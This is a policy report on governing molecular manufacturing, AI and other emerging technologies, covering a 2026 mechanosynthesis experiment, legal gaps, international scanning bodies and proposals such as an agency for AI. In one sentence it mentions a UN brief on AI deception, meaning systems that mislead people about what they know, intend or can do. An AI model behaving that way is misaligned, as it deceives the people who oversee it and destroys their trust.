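*Risks from atomically precise manufacturing*, a profile by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, sets out the main fears. If many people owned such factories, some could make weapons as destructive as nuclear bombs or engineered pandemics. States might develop new kinds of weapons, and design and test them much faster. Better computers might also speed up the development of dangerous AI. The profile also lists possible benefits, including better medicine, cheaper solar power and defensive weapons that do not threaten everyone, and it does not conclude that the technology would be harmful overall.

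A molecular factory could rearrange atoms but not turn one element into another, so a nuclear bomb would still need enriched uranium or plutonium. Controls on those materials would remain useful, although the factory might make enrichment equipment easier to obtain.

The risk of an arms race is harder to dismiss. Countries can roughly estimate each other's military strength today because shipyards and missile plants are large and filling an arsenal takes years. Even with familiar weapons, a state that could build thousands of drones in a week from a shed full of equipment would give its rivals little warning, and they might feel pressure to strike first.

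The best-known fear is "grey goo", Drexler's 1986 term for machines that escape and consume the natural world to make copies of themselves. He and Chris Phoenix later argued in *Safe exponential manufacturing* (2004) that molecular manufacturing does not need self-replicating machines. A factory could use fixed tools that cannot move about or feed themselves, much as a lathe can make parts for another lathe. Somebody would have to build a runaway replicator on purpose, which would be difficult and have little obvious use. They thought deliberate misuse, especially for weapons, deserved more attention.

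This argument deals well with accidents, but it does not rule out the spread of factories, which could multiply without being able to survive in the wild. If every desktop factory could make the parts for another one each day, one factory could become more than a billion in 30 days, given enough materials and people to assemble them.

### Eighteen carbon atoms on silicon

Molecular manufacturing had few experimental results behind it for decades, though the evidence has recently improved. In May 2026, Cowie, Deimert and colleagues reported in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* that they had used mechanical positioning to place pairs of carbon atoms on silicon. The team works at CBN Nano Technologies in Ottawa and includes Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, two long-standing advocates of molecular manufacturing.

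An ordinary scanning tunnelling microscope moves a sharp metal tip over a flat surface and measures a tiny current between them. The Ottawa team turned this arrangement round. They scattered tall molecules over one surface, and held a silicon chip with a flat end above them. Each upright molecule served both as the microscope's tip and as a tool that carried two carbon atoms. At 4 kelvin, four degrees above absolute zero, they placed a pair of atoms like this:

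1. Remove two hydrogen atoms from the silicon with pulses of voltage, which leaves two reactive sites.
2. Raise the voltage on the molecule to knock off an iodine atom that caps its carbon pair.
3. Line the molecule up under the reactive sites and switch the voltage off, so that no current drives the reaction.
4. Move the surfaces together, 50 trillionths of a metre further on each try, and take a new image after each one.
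5. Pull back. The carbon has bonded to the silicon, and its bond to the tool molecule breaks.

The team then moved to a fresh molecule and repeated the procedure. They set nine pairs, or 18 atoms, in the shape of an X. They also added a second pair to one already in place, which made a chain of four carbon atoms. To test how reliable the method was, they built two such chains side by side, in four steps:

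| Step | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Place one carbon pair | 184 of 197 | 93% |
| Place a second pair next to it | 71 of 73 | 97% |
| Extend one pair to four atoms | 45 of 49 | 92% |
| Extend the other pair to four atoms | 27 of 32 | 84% |

These are good results for a new kind of chemistry, and they weaken Smalley's case because the tool released the carbon and the bond formed where the team wanted it. The most common identifiable error, in 9 of 351 attempts, was that the tool pulled a hydrogen atom off the surface instead. But the experiment shows control over only a small family of reactions on one type of surface, and Smalley doubted that such control could be general.

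A factory would need far better reliability. If the four rates in the table are independent, the chance of completing all four steps without an error is about 70%. At 93% per placement, a structure of 100 carbon pairs would be perfect about once in a thousand tries. A part with a million placements would need a failure rate below one in a million for an even chance of being perfect. Inspecting small parts and discarding the bad ones would help, but it would not be practical if nearly all of them had to be discarded.

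Speed is a bigger obstacle. A kilogram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²⁵ atoms. A single tool placing one pair of atoms a second, which is surely much faster than this procedure, would need roughly 8 × 10¹⁷ years to place them all. To finish in three days, a factory would need about 100 trillion tools, each placing a million pairs a second. Cowie and colleagues used each tool molecule for one donation before moving to another.

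No one has used mechanosynthesis to build a working machine part, let alone another tool. The Ottawa patterns lie on a silicon surface and stayed unchanged for days to weeks at 4 kelvin, which is little evidence of whether they would last in a warm factory. The work is a real advance towards the third step of Drexler's process, but it does not address most of the other steps.

The Canadian government paid for part of the research through an innovation fund, and a banknote company paid for the rest. A government that funds such work does not need a treaty to ask for safety reviews or early notice of important results.

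### A desktop factory traced through the rules

Suppose a company in an EU country one day sells a molecular factory the size of a microwave oven. It runs on electricity and acetylene, follows designs its owner downloads, and can make solid objects and small amounts of chemicals.

Chemical law would hardly apply to the factory. REACH requires registration of substances, but articles are mostly exempt unless they are meant to release a substance. An article is an object whose shape matters more to its function than its chemical composition does, so the factory would be one, as would a knife or a drone that it made. Loose nanotubes made by its owner would count as a substance, but registration starts at one tonne a year, and millions of owners could each stay below that limit. The German authorities' finding about companies that make their own nanoforms is a small-scale example of the same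 problem.

Early4AdMa would come a little closer to covering molecular manufacturing. The OECD's description of advanced materials explicitly includes those from bottom-up manufacturing, so experts could screen what a molecular factory made. However, their questions concern toxicity, exposure, regulation and the environment, so a strong material that raised none of these concerns could easily pass even if somebody might use it for a weapon.

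Export control lists define goods by their technical features, and none is known to include a molecular factory. Governments could add one, but doing so through the Wassenaar Arrangement would be slow, and any member could veto it. Until then, exporters would need a licence mainly under "catch-all" rules. In the EU, these cover unlisted goods when the exporter knows, or the authorities have warned it, that the buyer intends to use them for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. A buyer with such plans would presumably hide them from the exporter, so the rules could miss the sale.

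The factory's designs would be even harder to control. Export rules can cover know-how as well as goods, but they generally exempt information that is already public. If the design files for an unlisted factory were already on the internet, listing the factory later would do little to restrict them.

The weapons conventions would do better, because they ban weapons by purpose. The Chemical Weapons Convention would still apply to a poison made as a weapon in a desktop factory. Equipment used to make an agent such as sarin can itself count as a chemical weapons production facility. Controls on ingredients would also help, since a factory that received only acetylene could not make sarin, which contains phosphorus and fluorine. They would help less with fentanyl, which contains only carbon and hydrogen, both found in acetylene, and nitrogen and oxygen, both found in air.

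The Biological Weapons Convention is as broad in its own field. It forbids biological agents and toxins "whatever their origin or method of production" in types and quantities that have no peaceful justification. But it has no inspectors, and it is unclear whether a self-copying machine with no biological parts would count as a biological agent.

| What someone makes or shares | Measure most likely to apply | What it would miss |
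|---|---|---|
| The factory | Catch-all export rules | Sales at home and buyers who hide their plans |
| Designs for the factory | Export rules, once governments list it | Files already in public |
| Loose nanotubes | EU and national chemical law | In the EU, under a tonne a year per maker |
| A poison intended as a weapon | Chemical Weapons Convention | Production that no state declares |
| A germ or toxin intended as a weapon | Biological Weapons Convention | Any production, since nobody inspects |
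| Small armed drones | Laws of war and export rules | A state's own stockpile |
| A self-copying machine that is not alive | Perhaps none before someone uses it as a weapon | Development and possession |

The law already forbids some of the worst products of molecular manufacturing, and its main weakness there is detection. Inspectors visit declared plants, but someone making a banned product at home would not declare the site. Molecular manufacturing machines and their designs fall into a governance gap in the strict sense, because no international measure limits who may build or own such a machine.

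### Proposals for control

The Foresight Institute, which Drexler helped to found, drew up guidelines for developers after a workshop in 1999 and later revised them. Under the guidelines, artificial replicators must not be able to copy themselves in a natural environment. Developers could ensure this by making a device depend on an artificial fuel or on broadcast instructions, so that it would stop working if it escaped. The guidelines also recommend designs that prevent machines from evolving and that let investigators trace them. This is good engineering advice for a careful developer, but it is voluntary and does little to stop someone who wants a weapon.

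Phoenix and Mike Treder founded the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology in 2002 because they thought deliberate misuse was the larger problem. They proposed that a single international programme develop the technology first, then widely distribute factories with built-in locks that allowed only approved products. In one version, owners would keep much of their freedom to design things because they could freely combine tiny standard blocks that the programme had already approved.

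The plan allows for the resistance that a ban on something so useful will meet. But it depends on rival powers trusting one programme with an extremely valuable machine, and on nobody ever breaking the factories' locks, since one unlocked factory could make more unlocked ones. A well-funded international programme would also bring the technology closer, which is hard to justify if the main concern is its risks.

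### Whether it is too early for rules

80,000 Hours gives several reasons for doing little about molecular manufacturing now. The technology may be impossible. Early work may have no effect on how it develops, and there will very likely be warning signs, such as companies forming around it. Publicity might attract investment and speed up development. Pandemics, nuclear weapons and AI may deserve the effort more.

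These are strong arguments against a treaty. Its drafters would have to define a machine that nobody can build, and they could easily choose the wrong design. A ban based on purpose would avoid that difficulty, but most of what a general-purpose factory made would be harmless, so inspectors would struggle to know what to look for.

The argument from warning signs, however, assumes that somebody is watching for them and knows what they are. Snodin estimated that in 2022 about one full-time person in the world worked on strategy for the technology. The Ottawa experiment suggests some signs that such a person could write down in advance:

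- error rates that fall from several in a hundred to one in thousands
- mechanosynthesis at room temperature
- many tools that work at once
- a tool that builds a working copy of itself
- a research group that suddenly stops publishing.

Preparing such a list would take almost no resources and would probably not speed up the research much, since anyone in the field already knows these goals. The evidence seems to best support preparing it now and leaving rules for later.

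### Two forecasts and the effect of AI

In 2003 Phoenix thought molecular manufacturing could well arrive in the 2010s. It did not, and the best published result in 2026 is a pattern of 18 atoms. Phoenix reasoned from engineering designs and seems to have underestimated how long the first experimental steps would take. Snodin guesses that there is a 4–5% chance of advanced nanotechnology arriving by 2040, but stresses that the figure is unstable. Neither forecast is based on a measured trend.

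AI affects the two forecasts differently. Snodin added together two cases. In one, the technology arrives without help from transformative AI, meaning AI with effects on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, and he gave this 1–2%. In the other, such AI comes first and speeds up the research:

16% chance of transformative AI by 2040 × 50% chance that the technology is possible × 40% chance that it follows by 2040 ≈ 3%

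Most of his total therefore comes from AI. The first number looks low in late 2026, after several years of fast progress. If it were 60% and the others stayed the same, the second case alone would give a 12% chance. That is still unlikely, and the estimate is only as reliable as the other two guesses, but few governments would ignore that chance of a technology this powerful.

How much AI would help is uncertain. It could design tool molecules, simulate reactions and run microscopes day and night, but each new reaction would still need a physical experiment, and AI could not make the stiff machinery in Drexler's designs work if the laws of physics rule it out. 80,000 Hours adds that automated research would itself transform the world, so plans made today might no longer apply.

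Phoenix's forecast date has passed, but his *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory* (2003) also argues that a complete factory might follow quite soon after the first small device that could build by mechanosynthesis, because engineers could prepare the designs in advance. AI makes that more plausible, since design is the part of the work it could speed up most. The expectation of a long, visible period of development supports the case for waiting, but that period could then turn out to be short.

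### The five questions

Nanomaterial rules cover the toxicity of substances fairly broadly, but they were never meant to deal with weapons or machines. International law covers molecular manufacturing only through some of its products and uses.

The OECD recommendation has 41 adherents, not including China or India. European law also affects companies outside the EU, which must meet its requirements to sell their goods there. Nearly every state belongs to the two weapons conventions, but these do not cover the machines that might make the weapons.

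Only national and EU laws oblige companies to do anything about nanomaterials. The OECD and ISO texts shape those laws and supply the tests. This is useful, and probably the most either body could do. Nobody has a specific international duty concerning molecular manufacturing, not even to report research on it.

European and national regulators check compliance, but in the EU they have examined only a small share of nanoform registrations. The OECD relies on governments to report on themselves. Fourteen of the 41 adherents answered its latest survey individually, and the EU's answer described its members' collective position.

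Chemicals are supposed to be registered before they are sold, but the tests that registration relies on became available long after the first nanomaterial products, and the German review shows that the delay still matters. Molecular manufacturing is the only technology in this report that governments could prepare for before there is anything to regulate. The earliest warning would currently probably be a voluntarily published scientific paper, and no international body is responsible for monitoring such papers.

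## Existing bodies that watch several technologies

Several international bodies have mandates broad enough to cover AI, quantum technology and molecular manufacturing. They use two main methods. Horizon scanning is a regular, organised search for early signs of new technologies and their risks. Technology assessment is a structured study of one technology's likely effects, to inform decisions about it. Most of these bodies can only advise, so the value of their warnings depends on what the recipients can do.

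### The Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board

António Guterres created the Scientific Advisory Board in August 2023 to give the UN's leaders quick advice on science. It has eight outside experts and seven members from UN organisations, according to the Science and Diplomacy Joint Programme's *Annual Programme Narrative Progress Report* (2026). The programme that supports the Board has an approved budget of $2.14 million for about three years, or roughly $700,000 a year. Its donors include an Italian foundation, which gave $1 million, and Quebec's research fund.

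The Board produces a lot for that money. In 2025 it finished nine short briefs, three more than planned, on subjects including quantum computing, ways to verify claims about frontier AI, and deep-sea mining. It also briefed Guterres on synthetic biology and on neurotechnology, meaning devices that read or alter brain activity. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Publications* page lists a March 2026 brief on AI deception, which covers systems that mislead people about what they know, intend or can do.

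The UN Scientific Advisory Board's brief *Quantum Computing* (2025) recommends that countries work together early to set norms and reduce risks. It carries a disclaimer that the views are the Board's and not necessarily those of the UN, so the recommendation does not commit anyone, including the UN, which asked for it.

The UN Scientific Advisory Board also scans the horizon every year. For *Horizon Scanning 2026* (2026), it consulted 192 scientists and technologists about the next 12 months and the next five years. They saw governance gaps as the main source of risk and wanted the UN, among other things, to lead on global norms. The key messages concentrate on AI and biotechnology and mention neither quantum technology nor nanotechnology. The five-year limit makes sense for a body that advises busy officials, but it practically rules out molecular manufacturing, which few people expect so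 soon.

It is hard to tell whether the advice changes officials' decisions, because the Science and Diplomacy Joint Programme measures its success by counting briefs, experts consulted and new contacts between scientific institutions and UN country offices. It made 26 such contacts against a target of 24. The programme also reports trouble convening the Board's members regularly and finding lasting funding.

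The Board may not last either. Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026, and his successor could let it lapse. The previous Secretary-General, Ban Ki-moon, also had a scientific advisory board, which ended with his term in 2016.

### Other bodies in Geneva, New York and Paris

The 43 member states of the UN Commission on Science and Technology for Development meet in Geneva for a week each year and draft non-binding resolutions for the UN's Economic and Social Council. UN Trade and Development (UNCTAD) provides the Commission's staff. Technology foresight and assessment was one of the Commission's two main themes in 2025, and UNCTAD has helped Seychelles, South Africa and Zambia try out assessments of energy and farming technologies. This is useful training for countries that have no office for such work. However, because the Commission's subject is development, it focuses mostly on how poorer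 countries can benefit from a technology, and weapons are outside its remit.

Since 2018, the UN Secretary-General has sent the General Assembly a series of reports on how science and technology affect international security and disarmament. The reports survey AI and other fields for diplomats who may know little about them. A separate Advisory Board on Disarmament Matters worked on foresight in 2024 and 2025. According to UNIDIR (2025), the UN's disarmament research institute, the Board heard briefings on AI, quantum technologies, and the combination of new technologies with existing weapons. It also examined how new technology could help inspectors. The Assembly can start negotiations in response to such advice, but it doesn't have to.

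The OECD has gone further than the UN bodies in turning studies into agreed texts. Its Global Forum on Technology, created in 2022, brings together governments, companies and researchers, and began with quantum technologies, synthetic biology and immersive technologies such as virtual reality. The forum is only for discussion, but OECD members can adopt recommendations, such as the one on responsible quantum technology. The OECD's work on AI, mostly done outside the forum, has had more legal effect, since the Council of Europe's treaty on AI takes its definition of an AI system largely from the OECD's. Although this is only a definition, it shows that experts can shape a binding text when they already have wording that governments need.

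The Geneva Science and Diplomacy Anticipator (GESDA), a foundation that Swiss authorities set up in 2019, looks further ahead than the other bodies in this section. Each year it asks scientists what their fields might achieve in 5, 10 and 25 years, and publishes the answers as the *Science Breakthrough Radar*. AI and quantum technology are among its main subjects. GESDA's foresight has not produced any rules, but its work on quantum computing led to the Open Quantum Institute at CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva. The institute helps researchers from poorer countries use quantum computers.

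| Body | AI | Quantum technology | Molecular manufacturing | Has a finding led to a rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific Advisory Board | Briefs on verification and deception | Brief in 2025 | No study known | None known |
| Commission on Science and Technology for Development | Yes, mainly as a matter of development | No major study known | No study known | None known |
| Disarmament reports and advisory board | Yes | Briefings in 2024–25 | No study known | None known |
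| OECD | Yes, mostly outside its technology forum | Yes | No study known, though much on nanomaterials | Recommendations, and a definition now in a treaty |
| GESDA | Yes | Yes | No study known | No, but it led to a new institute |

### The OECD framework applied to one technology

In April 2024 the OECD published general advice on how to prepare for a technology before its effects are clear. The OECD's *Framework for Anticipatory Governance of Emerging Technologies* has five elements, which depend on each other:

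1. build values into the whole innovation process
2. improve foresight and technology assessment
3. involve the people with a stake in the technology and the wider public
4. make regulation agile and adaptive
5. strengthen international cooperation on science and norms.

A government that funds research on mechanosynthesis, the basis of molecular manufacturing, as Canada does, could start by attaching conditions to its grants. Before receiving money, a team would have to explain how it would keep a self-copying device inside the laboratory and agree to warn the funding agency about certain results before publishing them. This would build safety into the research while the design is still easy to change.

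Foresight would take two or three analysts with a written list of warning signs like those the Ottawa experiment suggests. When one of these signs appeared, the government would order a full assessment of what the technique could make, how soon, and who else was close to it.

The analysts would then need to consult chemists, who know best what is feasible. Some chemists have careers or companies that depend on the answer, so the government should also ask sceptical scientists, weapons inspectors and members of the public. A small consultation might be wise at first, because a national debate about desktop weapons factories would attract the kind of publicity that 80,000 Hours worries about.

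If the assessment found a real danger, Parliament could turn to agile regulation. It could let a regulator license the first tool-building devices for two years at a time, and only in closed laboratories. The regulator would revise the conditions at every renewal, so Parliament would not have to write a permanent law for a machine whose final form is unknown.

The government could do all but the last part of that alone. It could share its list of warning signs with other countries that fund the research, ask the OPCW's scientific panel about chemical weapons, and propose common licensing conditions. Without common conditions, a company that disliked the rules could move abroad.

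The framework is sensible and would cost a government little to follow, but it leaves the hardest choices open. The OECD says that how to apply each element depends on the technology's context, so a government must decide for itself which result should trigger an assessment and who must act on it. A government could hold workshops on every element and still not know how to respond when a warning sign appeared. China, which would matter for any advanced technology, is also not an OECD member.

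### A scan inside the biodiversity treaty

The Convention on Biological Diversity (CBD), a 1992 treaty with 196 parties, has tried foresight on synthetic biology, the design or redesign of genes, organisms and biological systems. Synthetic biology is relevant to a nature treaty because an engineered organism, once released, can breed with wild relatives and cross borders. The United States, a leader in biotechnology, is not a party.

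In 2018 the parties agreed that they needed regular scanning of the field, but they did not set it up until their conference in Montreal in December 2022, where they disagreed about how regular it should be. Third World Network, an advocacy group critical of genetic engineering, reports that they settled on a trial lasting one "intersessional period", the time between two conferences. The treaty's scientific committee, in which governments are represented, would then review how well the trial had worked and advise whether to extend it.

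The CBD's *Synthetic biology* (2024), a note by the secretariat for that committee, sets out the four steps of the process: gather information, organise and summarise it, assess it, and report the results. A new group of experts from several disciplines supported the work. The secretariat also had outsiders comment on the results and the method, and summarised their comments in the CBD's *Synthesis of peer review comments on the outcomes and methodology* (2024).

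The experts worked through 2023 and early 2024 and chose a few topics for closer study. Third World Network lists several engineered organisms among them:

- Gene drives: changes to an organism's genes that nearly all its offspring inherit, instead of about half. A drive that made female mosquitoes infertile could spread through a wild population and collapse it, which might help to control malaria.
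- Self-spreading vaccines: live, modified viruses that pass from animal to animal. One might protect wild bats against a disease before it reached people, but nobody could recall the virus if it changed.
- Self-limiting insects: insects with engineered genes that stop their offspring from surviving, so that releases shrink the population for a time.

The experts also picked out the growing use of AI to design biological systems and developing countries' small role in this research. The AI example shows that experts scanning one field can notice a risk that comes from another.

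The detection worked fairly well, because the list named specific technologies while some of them existed only in laboratories or on paper. But naming them so early also exposed the list to criticism. In slides that the CBD published, the expert group's own co-chairs called some applications of synthetic biology "largely speculative".

### From the findings to square brackets

The parties met in Cali, Colombia, in the autumn of 2024, and their decision, published by the CBD on 1 November, notes the scan and its outcomes in the preamble. It does not mention gene drives, self-spreading vaccines or self-limiting insects. It repeats the point about developing countries, and most of its text concerns a plan to help them with training, technology and shared knowledge. The parties also reaffirmed a precautionary approach to releasing such organisms, as they had before the scan. In 2018 they asked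 governments to assess the risks of each gene drive before releasing it.

The decision did not renew the scan either. It created another expert group to identify the possible benefits and harms of the latest developments, and allowed it one meeting in person. Sirinathsinghji and Lim (2024), in *COP16*, an article for Third World Network, describe "concerted efforts" to abolish the scanning process and call the decision "disappointingly hollow", though they accept that some assessment survived on a smaller scale. The new group met in Montreal for four days in May 2026 (CBD, *Report of the Ad Hoc Technical Expert Group on Synthetic Biology*, 2026).

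Governments discussed the matter again in Nairobi that summer. In a draft decision published by the CBD, a phrase about "the need for" regular horizon scanning is in square brackets, which mark text that negotiators have not agreed on. They also had not agreed whether to adopt the training plan or only take note of it. Third World Network reports that governments ran out of time to resolve their major differences and left much of the discussion to the next conference.

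That conference, held in Yerevan in October, adopted a decision on synthetic biology. The CBD's press release, *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway to accelerate global action for nature* (2026), lists synthetic biology among many other subjects and does not mention horizon scanning. Eight years after agreeing that they needed regular scanning, the parties have completed one known full round, which has led to no known binding rule.

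### Why the parties disagreed

Part of the dispute was about money. The Outreach Network for Gene Drive Research's *CBD SBSTTA 28 Position Paper on Synthetic Biology* (2026) argues that the treaty's limited funds should go to laboratories, equipment and trained regulators in the countries that need them. The network, which supports gene drive research, opposes repeating other bodies' assessments or "another horizon scanning with no practical impact".

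The objection is partly right. A health ministry without a biosafety laboratory can do little with a warning about a new mosquito, and the scan overlaps somewhat with the treaty's biosafety protocol, which already deals with the risks of modified organisms. The complaint about practical impact is weaker. The scan had little impact mainly because governments did so little with it, which is a poor reason to abolish it. Scanning also costs little compared with building laboratories, and regulators need to know what to prepare for.

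Supporters of the scan want information from people who are not selling the technology. Third World Network argues that governments need help separating hype from reality because companies and other interested groups make unverified claims about benefits. Risks can be exaggerated too, so a good scan would have to check claims about both.

This reflects a disagreement about whether synthetic biology is mainly a danger or an opportunity. A government that sees an opportunity has reason to fear that listing risks will lead to restrictions, much as the United States feared that the UN's AI panel would lead to regulation. The parties to the biodiversity treaty also take such decisions by consensus, because they have never agreed on a voting rule for matters of substance. A few determined opponents were therefore able to stop the scan from becoming permanent.

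### Where warnings stop

For a warning about a technology to lead to a rule, someone must notice the technology, someone must work out how much it matters, and someone with the power to decide must act.

For molecular manufacturing, the process fails at the first stage. None of these bodies is known to follow it, although there are very few laboratories to watch. This is by far the easiest failure to fix. GESDA already looks 25 years ahead and could add a question on mechanosynthesis to its yearly survey.

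AI and quantum technology get plenty of attention, so these bodies have little trouble detecting developments, but they assess them in less depth. An official can learn from a brief of a few pages that quantum computers threaten encryption, but not how much a given country should spend on replacing it or by when to replace it. The AI panel has more members and more time for its one subject, but it also depends on what companies choose to publish.

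Most warnings about AI, quantum technology and synthetic biology do not lead to a decision. The biodiversity case suggests that reaching a body that can decide is not enough. The scan's findings went to a treaty conference with full authority to act, which mostly moved on to other matters. The OPCW's members, who acted on the fentanyl finding, had a ban to apply, a vote and broad agreement that poisoning people was wrong. The biodiversity treaty's parties had only a general duty of caution, no vote and no agreement on whether the technology was good.

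A smaller defect of all these bodies is that recipients of their warnings do not have to respond, even to say that the evidence is too weak. A government can therefore ignore a finding without giving a reason that others could test.

### The five questions

These bodies have the widest formal scope of any measure on the three technologies, but they choose subjects that are already prominent, which is why AI appears in nearly every programme.

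The UN bodies address all 193 member states, while the OECD has far fewer members. Companies take part in several of these forums and supply much of the expertise, but none of the bodies imposes binding rules on them.

Nor do they create duties for states, except that the OECD can adopt binding decisions, which it has not done for AI or quantum technology. There is therefore no compliance to check, but outsiders could still check the forecasts by comparing old scans with what happened later. GESDA's first five-year predictions date from 2021, so 2026 is the first year anyone could score them.

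## Whether one global body could anticipate risks across fields

Existing bodies that scan for new technologies mostly overlook molecular manufacturing, and few of their warnings about AI or quantum computing lead to decisions. Several proposals go further, ranging from committees that could only persuade to a world order able to police individuals. On the evidence so far, fields could share the search for early signs of danger much more easily than they could share the power to make rules.

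### Three proposals for all technologies

ETC Group campaigns against corporate control of new technologies. Before the UN's Rio+20 summit on sustainable development in 2012, it urged governments to set a timetable for negotiating a treaty, the International Convention for the Evaluation of New Technologies. The convention would have a governing body and a scientific panel that could set up a working group on any technology that needed study. Working groups would draw on science and other forms of knowledge. ETC Group also wanted full participation by civil society and fair representation for developing countries and Indigenous peoples. The plan concentrates on evaluation, so its effect would depend on what the governing body did with the reports.

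Governments did not start negotiations at Rio. In 2015 they agreed instead on a Technology Facilitation Mechanism, which mainly helps countries share technology. According to ETC Group, the United States, Britain and Japan opposed any UN forum that would examine the social, economic and environmental effects of emerging technologies. ETC Group (2019) was still asking for a UN evaluation mechanism.

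In 2015, Gary Marchant, a law professor, and Wendell Wallach, an ethicist, proposed a much lighter arrangement in *Coordinating Technology Governance*, published in Issues in Science and Technology. Each emerging technology would have a Governance Coordination Committee, and the committees would discuss problems that cross fields in a shared council. Each committee would collect information on every rule and voluntary programme in its field, point out gaps and contradictions, and bring companies, officials and critics together. A committee on drones, for instance, might notice that the aviation regulator did not deal with privacy, and help work out who should.

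The committees would have no legal power. They would seek voluntary solutions first and recommend laws only if those failed, though they could remind an industry that a law would probably be more bureaucratic. They are designed mainly for the United States, with links to similar bodies abroad. Marchant and Wallach say funding is probably the hardest question. An earlier nanotechnology council relied on company membership fees of $50,000 a year, which made some campaign groups reluctant to take part.

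The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the most far-reaching case in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back. He imagines a history in which anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. A real bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and Bostrom thinks humanity was lucky that it does.

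His hypothesis is that, if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features:

- States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from committing even the most widely condemned crimes.
- The world has no reliable way to make states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
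- People and states have very different motives, and a few would cause mass destruction even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of humanity or a drop in world output of more than half lasting over a decade. He regards the hypothesis as an open question. If it is true, he argues, general protection would require far stronger global governance and preventive policing, including real-time worldwide surveillance. In some cases, this system would have to be in place before the invention was made.

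In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, a reply to an early version of the argument, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) was sceptical that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warned against relying too much on governance. His warning seems right about surveillance, because a system that could catch every maker of a banned weapon would also be ideal for a dictator. Bostrom's more limited suggestions are easier to accept, such as having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order so that laboratories need not own the machines. But that control is designed for biology and would do nothing about AI or quantum computers.

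### Agencies for AI alone

Other proposals would give an international body real power over one technology. The usual model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes peaceful nuclear technology and inspects nuclear sites. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes how an International AI Agency might grow out of arrangements that already exist:

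1. Government safety institutes test frontier models.
2. They work more closely together through their international network.
3. Governments use the AI summits to develop common safeguards.
4. The agency monitors whether countries comply.
5. It tries out audits and inspections of data centres.

A second treaty would give countries a reason to join by barring those without agency-certified AI regulation from importing the most advanced AI chips. Belfield points out that many steps in the supply chain for these chips depend on one to three companies, whereas each item on the nuclear suppliers' control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Inspectors would also have something visible to look for, since Belfield projects that the largest training run could need 5 gigawatts of power by 2030, about as much as a city of a million people.

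The plan works only if the best models still need enormous computing power. Belfield accepts that better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, would weaken the case considerably. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) want governments to be able to halt large training runs altogether. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, they suggest that experts regularly revise the computing limit as algorithms improve. But each reduction would bring more companies under the rules and make inspection harder.

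The August 2025 article from Inter Press Service proposed a milder version, an agency that would advise the General Assembly and the Security Council and would monitor and report on companies' safeguards. The UN's scientific panel on AI would be a subsidiary of the agency, because a panel needs a policy body to use its findings. Later that month, governments created the panel but not the agency.

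Nuclear history offers only limited encouragement. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology. Several discuss the Baruch Plan of 1946, under which an international organisation would have controlled nuclear raw materials and held a monopoly on dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. One of the reviewed works argues that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once each superpower could devastate the other and both wanted to limit the further spread of nuclear weapons. China could see an AI chip treaty led by the United States much as the Soviet Union saw the Baruch Plan.

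| Proposal | Technologies | Main power |
|---|---|---|
| ETC Group's convention | All | Evaluate and report |
| Marchant and Wallach's committees | One each, with a council for all | Coordinate and persuade |
| Bostrom's stronger global governance | All | Police individuals and make states cooperate |
| Belfield's agency and chip treaty | Frontier AI | Certify national rules, inspect data centres and withhold chips |

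The proposals that cover every technology therefore either have little power or need more than governments are likely to hand over. Belfield's proposed agency is strong in theory because advanced chips are scarce, and the other fields have no equally good substitute for them.

### What one body could do better

The best argument for a cross-field body is that it would watch technologies that have no regulator. A body with a mandate covering all technologies could follow mechanosynthesis, the basis of molecular manufacturing, from the first experiment, without waiting for governments to decide that the field deserved its own organisation.

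It could also notice risks that arise where fields meet. AI has already found weaknesses in widely used cryptography, a danger that a body monitoring only quantum hardware would have missed. Winickoff, writing for the OECD in 2018, saw convergence between technologies as one reason why governing them had become more important and more difficult. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) describes an older case. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, encouraged companies to replace ozone-destroying chemicals with hydrofluorocarbons, which are potent greenhouse gases. Separate treaties covered ozone and climate, and neither had authority over the other. The Protocol's members did not agree to phase down hydrofluorocarbons until 2016.

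The shortage of experts is another reason for the fields to share one body. Cihon and colleagues note that separate organisations must each hire machine learning specialists, who are in high demand, and that poorer countries and small campaign groups struggle to attend meetings all over the world. The same shortage probably affects quantum engineering, where few experts work for governments.

Finally, a permanent body would spare governments from negotiating a new one for each technology. Canada and France proposed an international panel on AI in 2018. The United States blocked the idea at the G7 in 2019, negotiations moved to the OECD, and the UN panel's members did not meet until March 2026. A permanent body could have begun studying AI without a new agreement, though the United States might have objected to that too.

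### Why the fields resist a single regulator

The technologies differ in who makes them, where a control would work and what an inspector could see:

| | Who makes it | Most promising point of control | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI | A few large companies | Advanced chips | Large data centres, but not every copy of a model |
| Quantum computers | Companies, universities and states | Refrigerators and other special parts | The machines, but not secret decryption |
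| Nanomaterials | Many manufacturers | Registration and sale | Samples of the product |
| Molecular manufacturing | No one yet, though a few laboratories do early research | None known | Published experiments |

An inspector who can audit a data centre has few skills that would help in a paint factory. One set of rules for all these fields would have to be so general that nobody could tell what it required.

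Prediction is also unreliable. Forecasts that molecular manufacturing would arrive in the 2010s were wrong, and official attempts to predict harm have a poor record. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, finds that formal technology assessment has rarely guided decisions in advance, as it was meant to. Assessors have tended to move on to easier questions, or the assessment has become a procedure that officials complete because they must.

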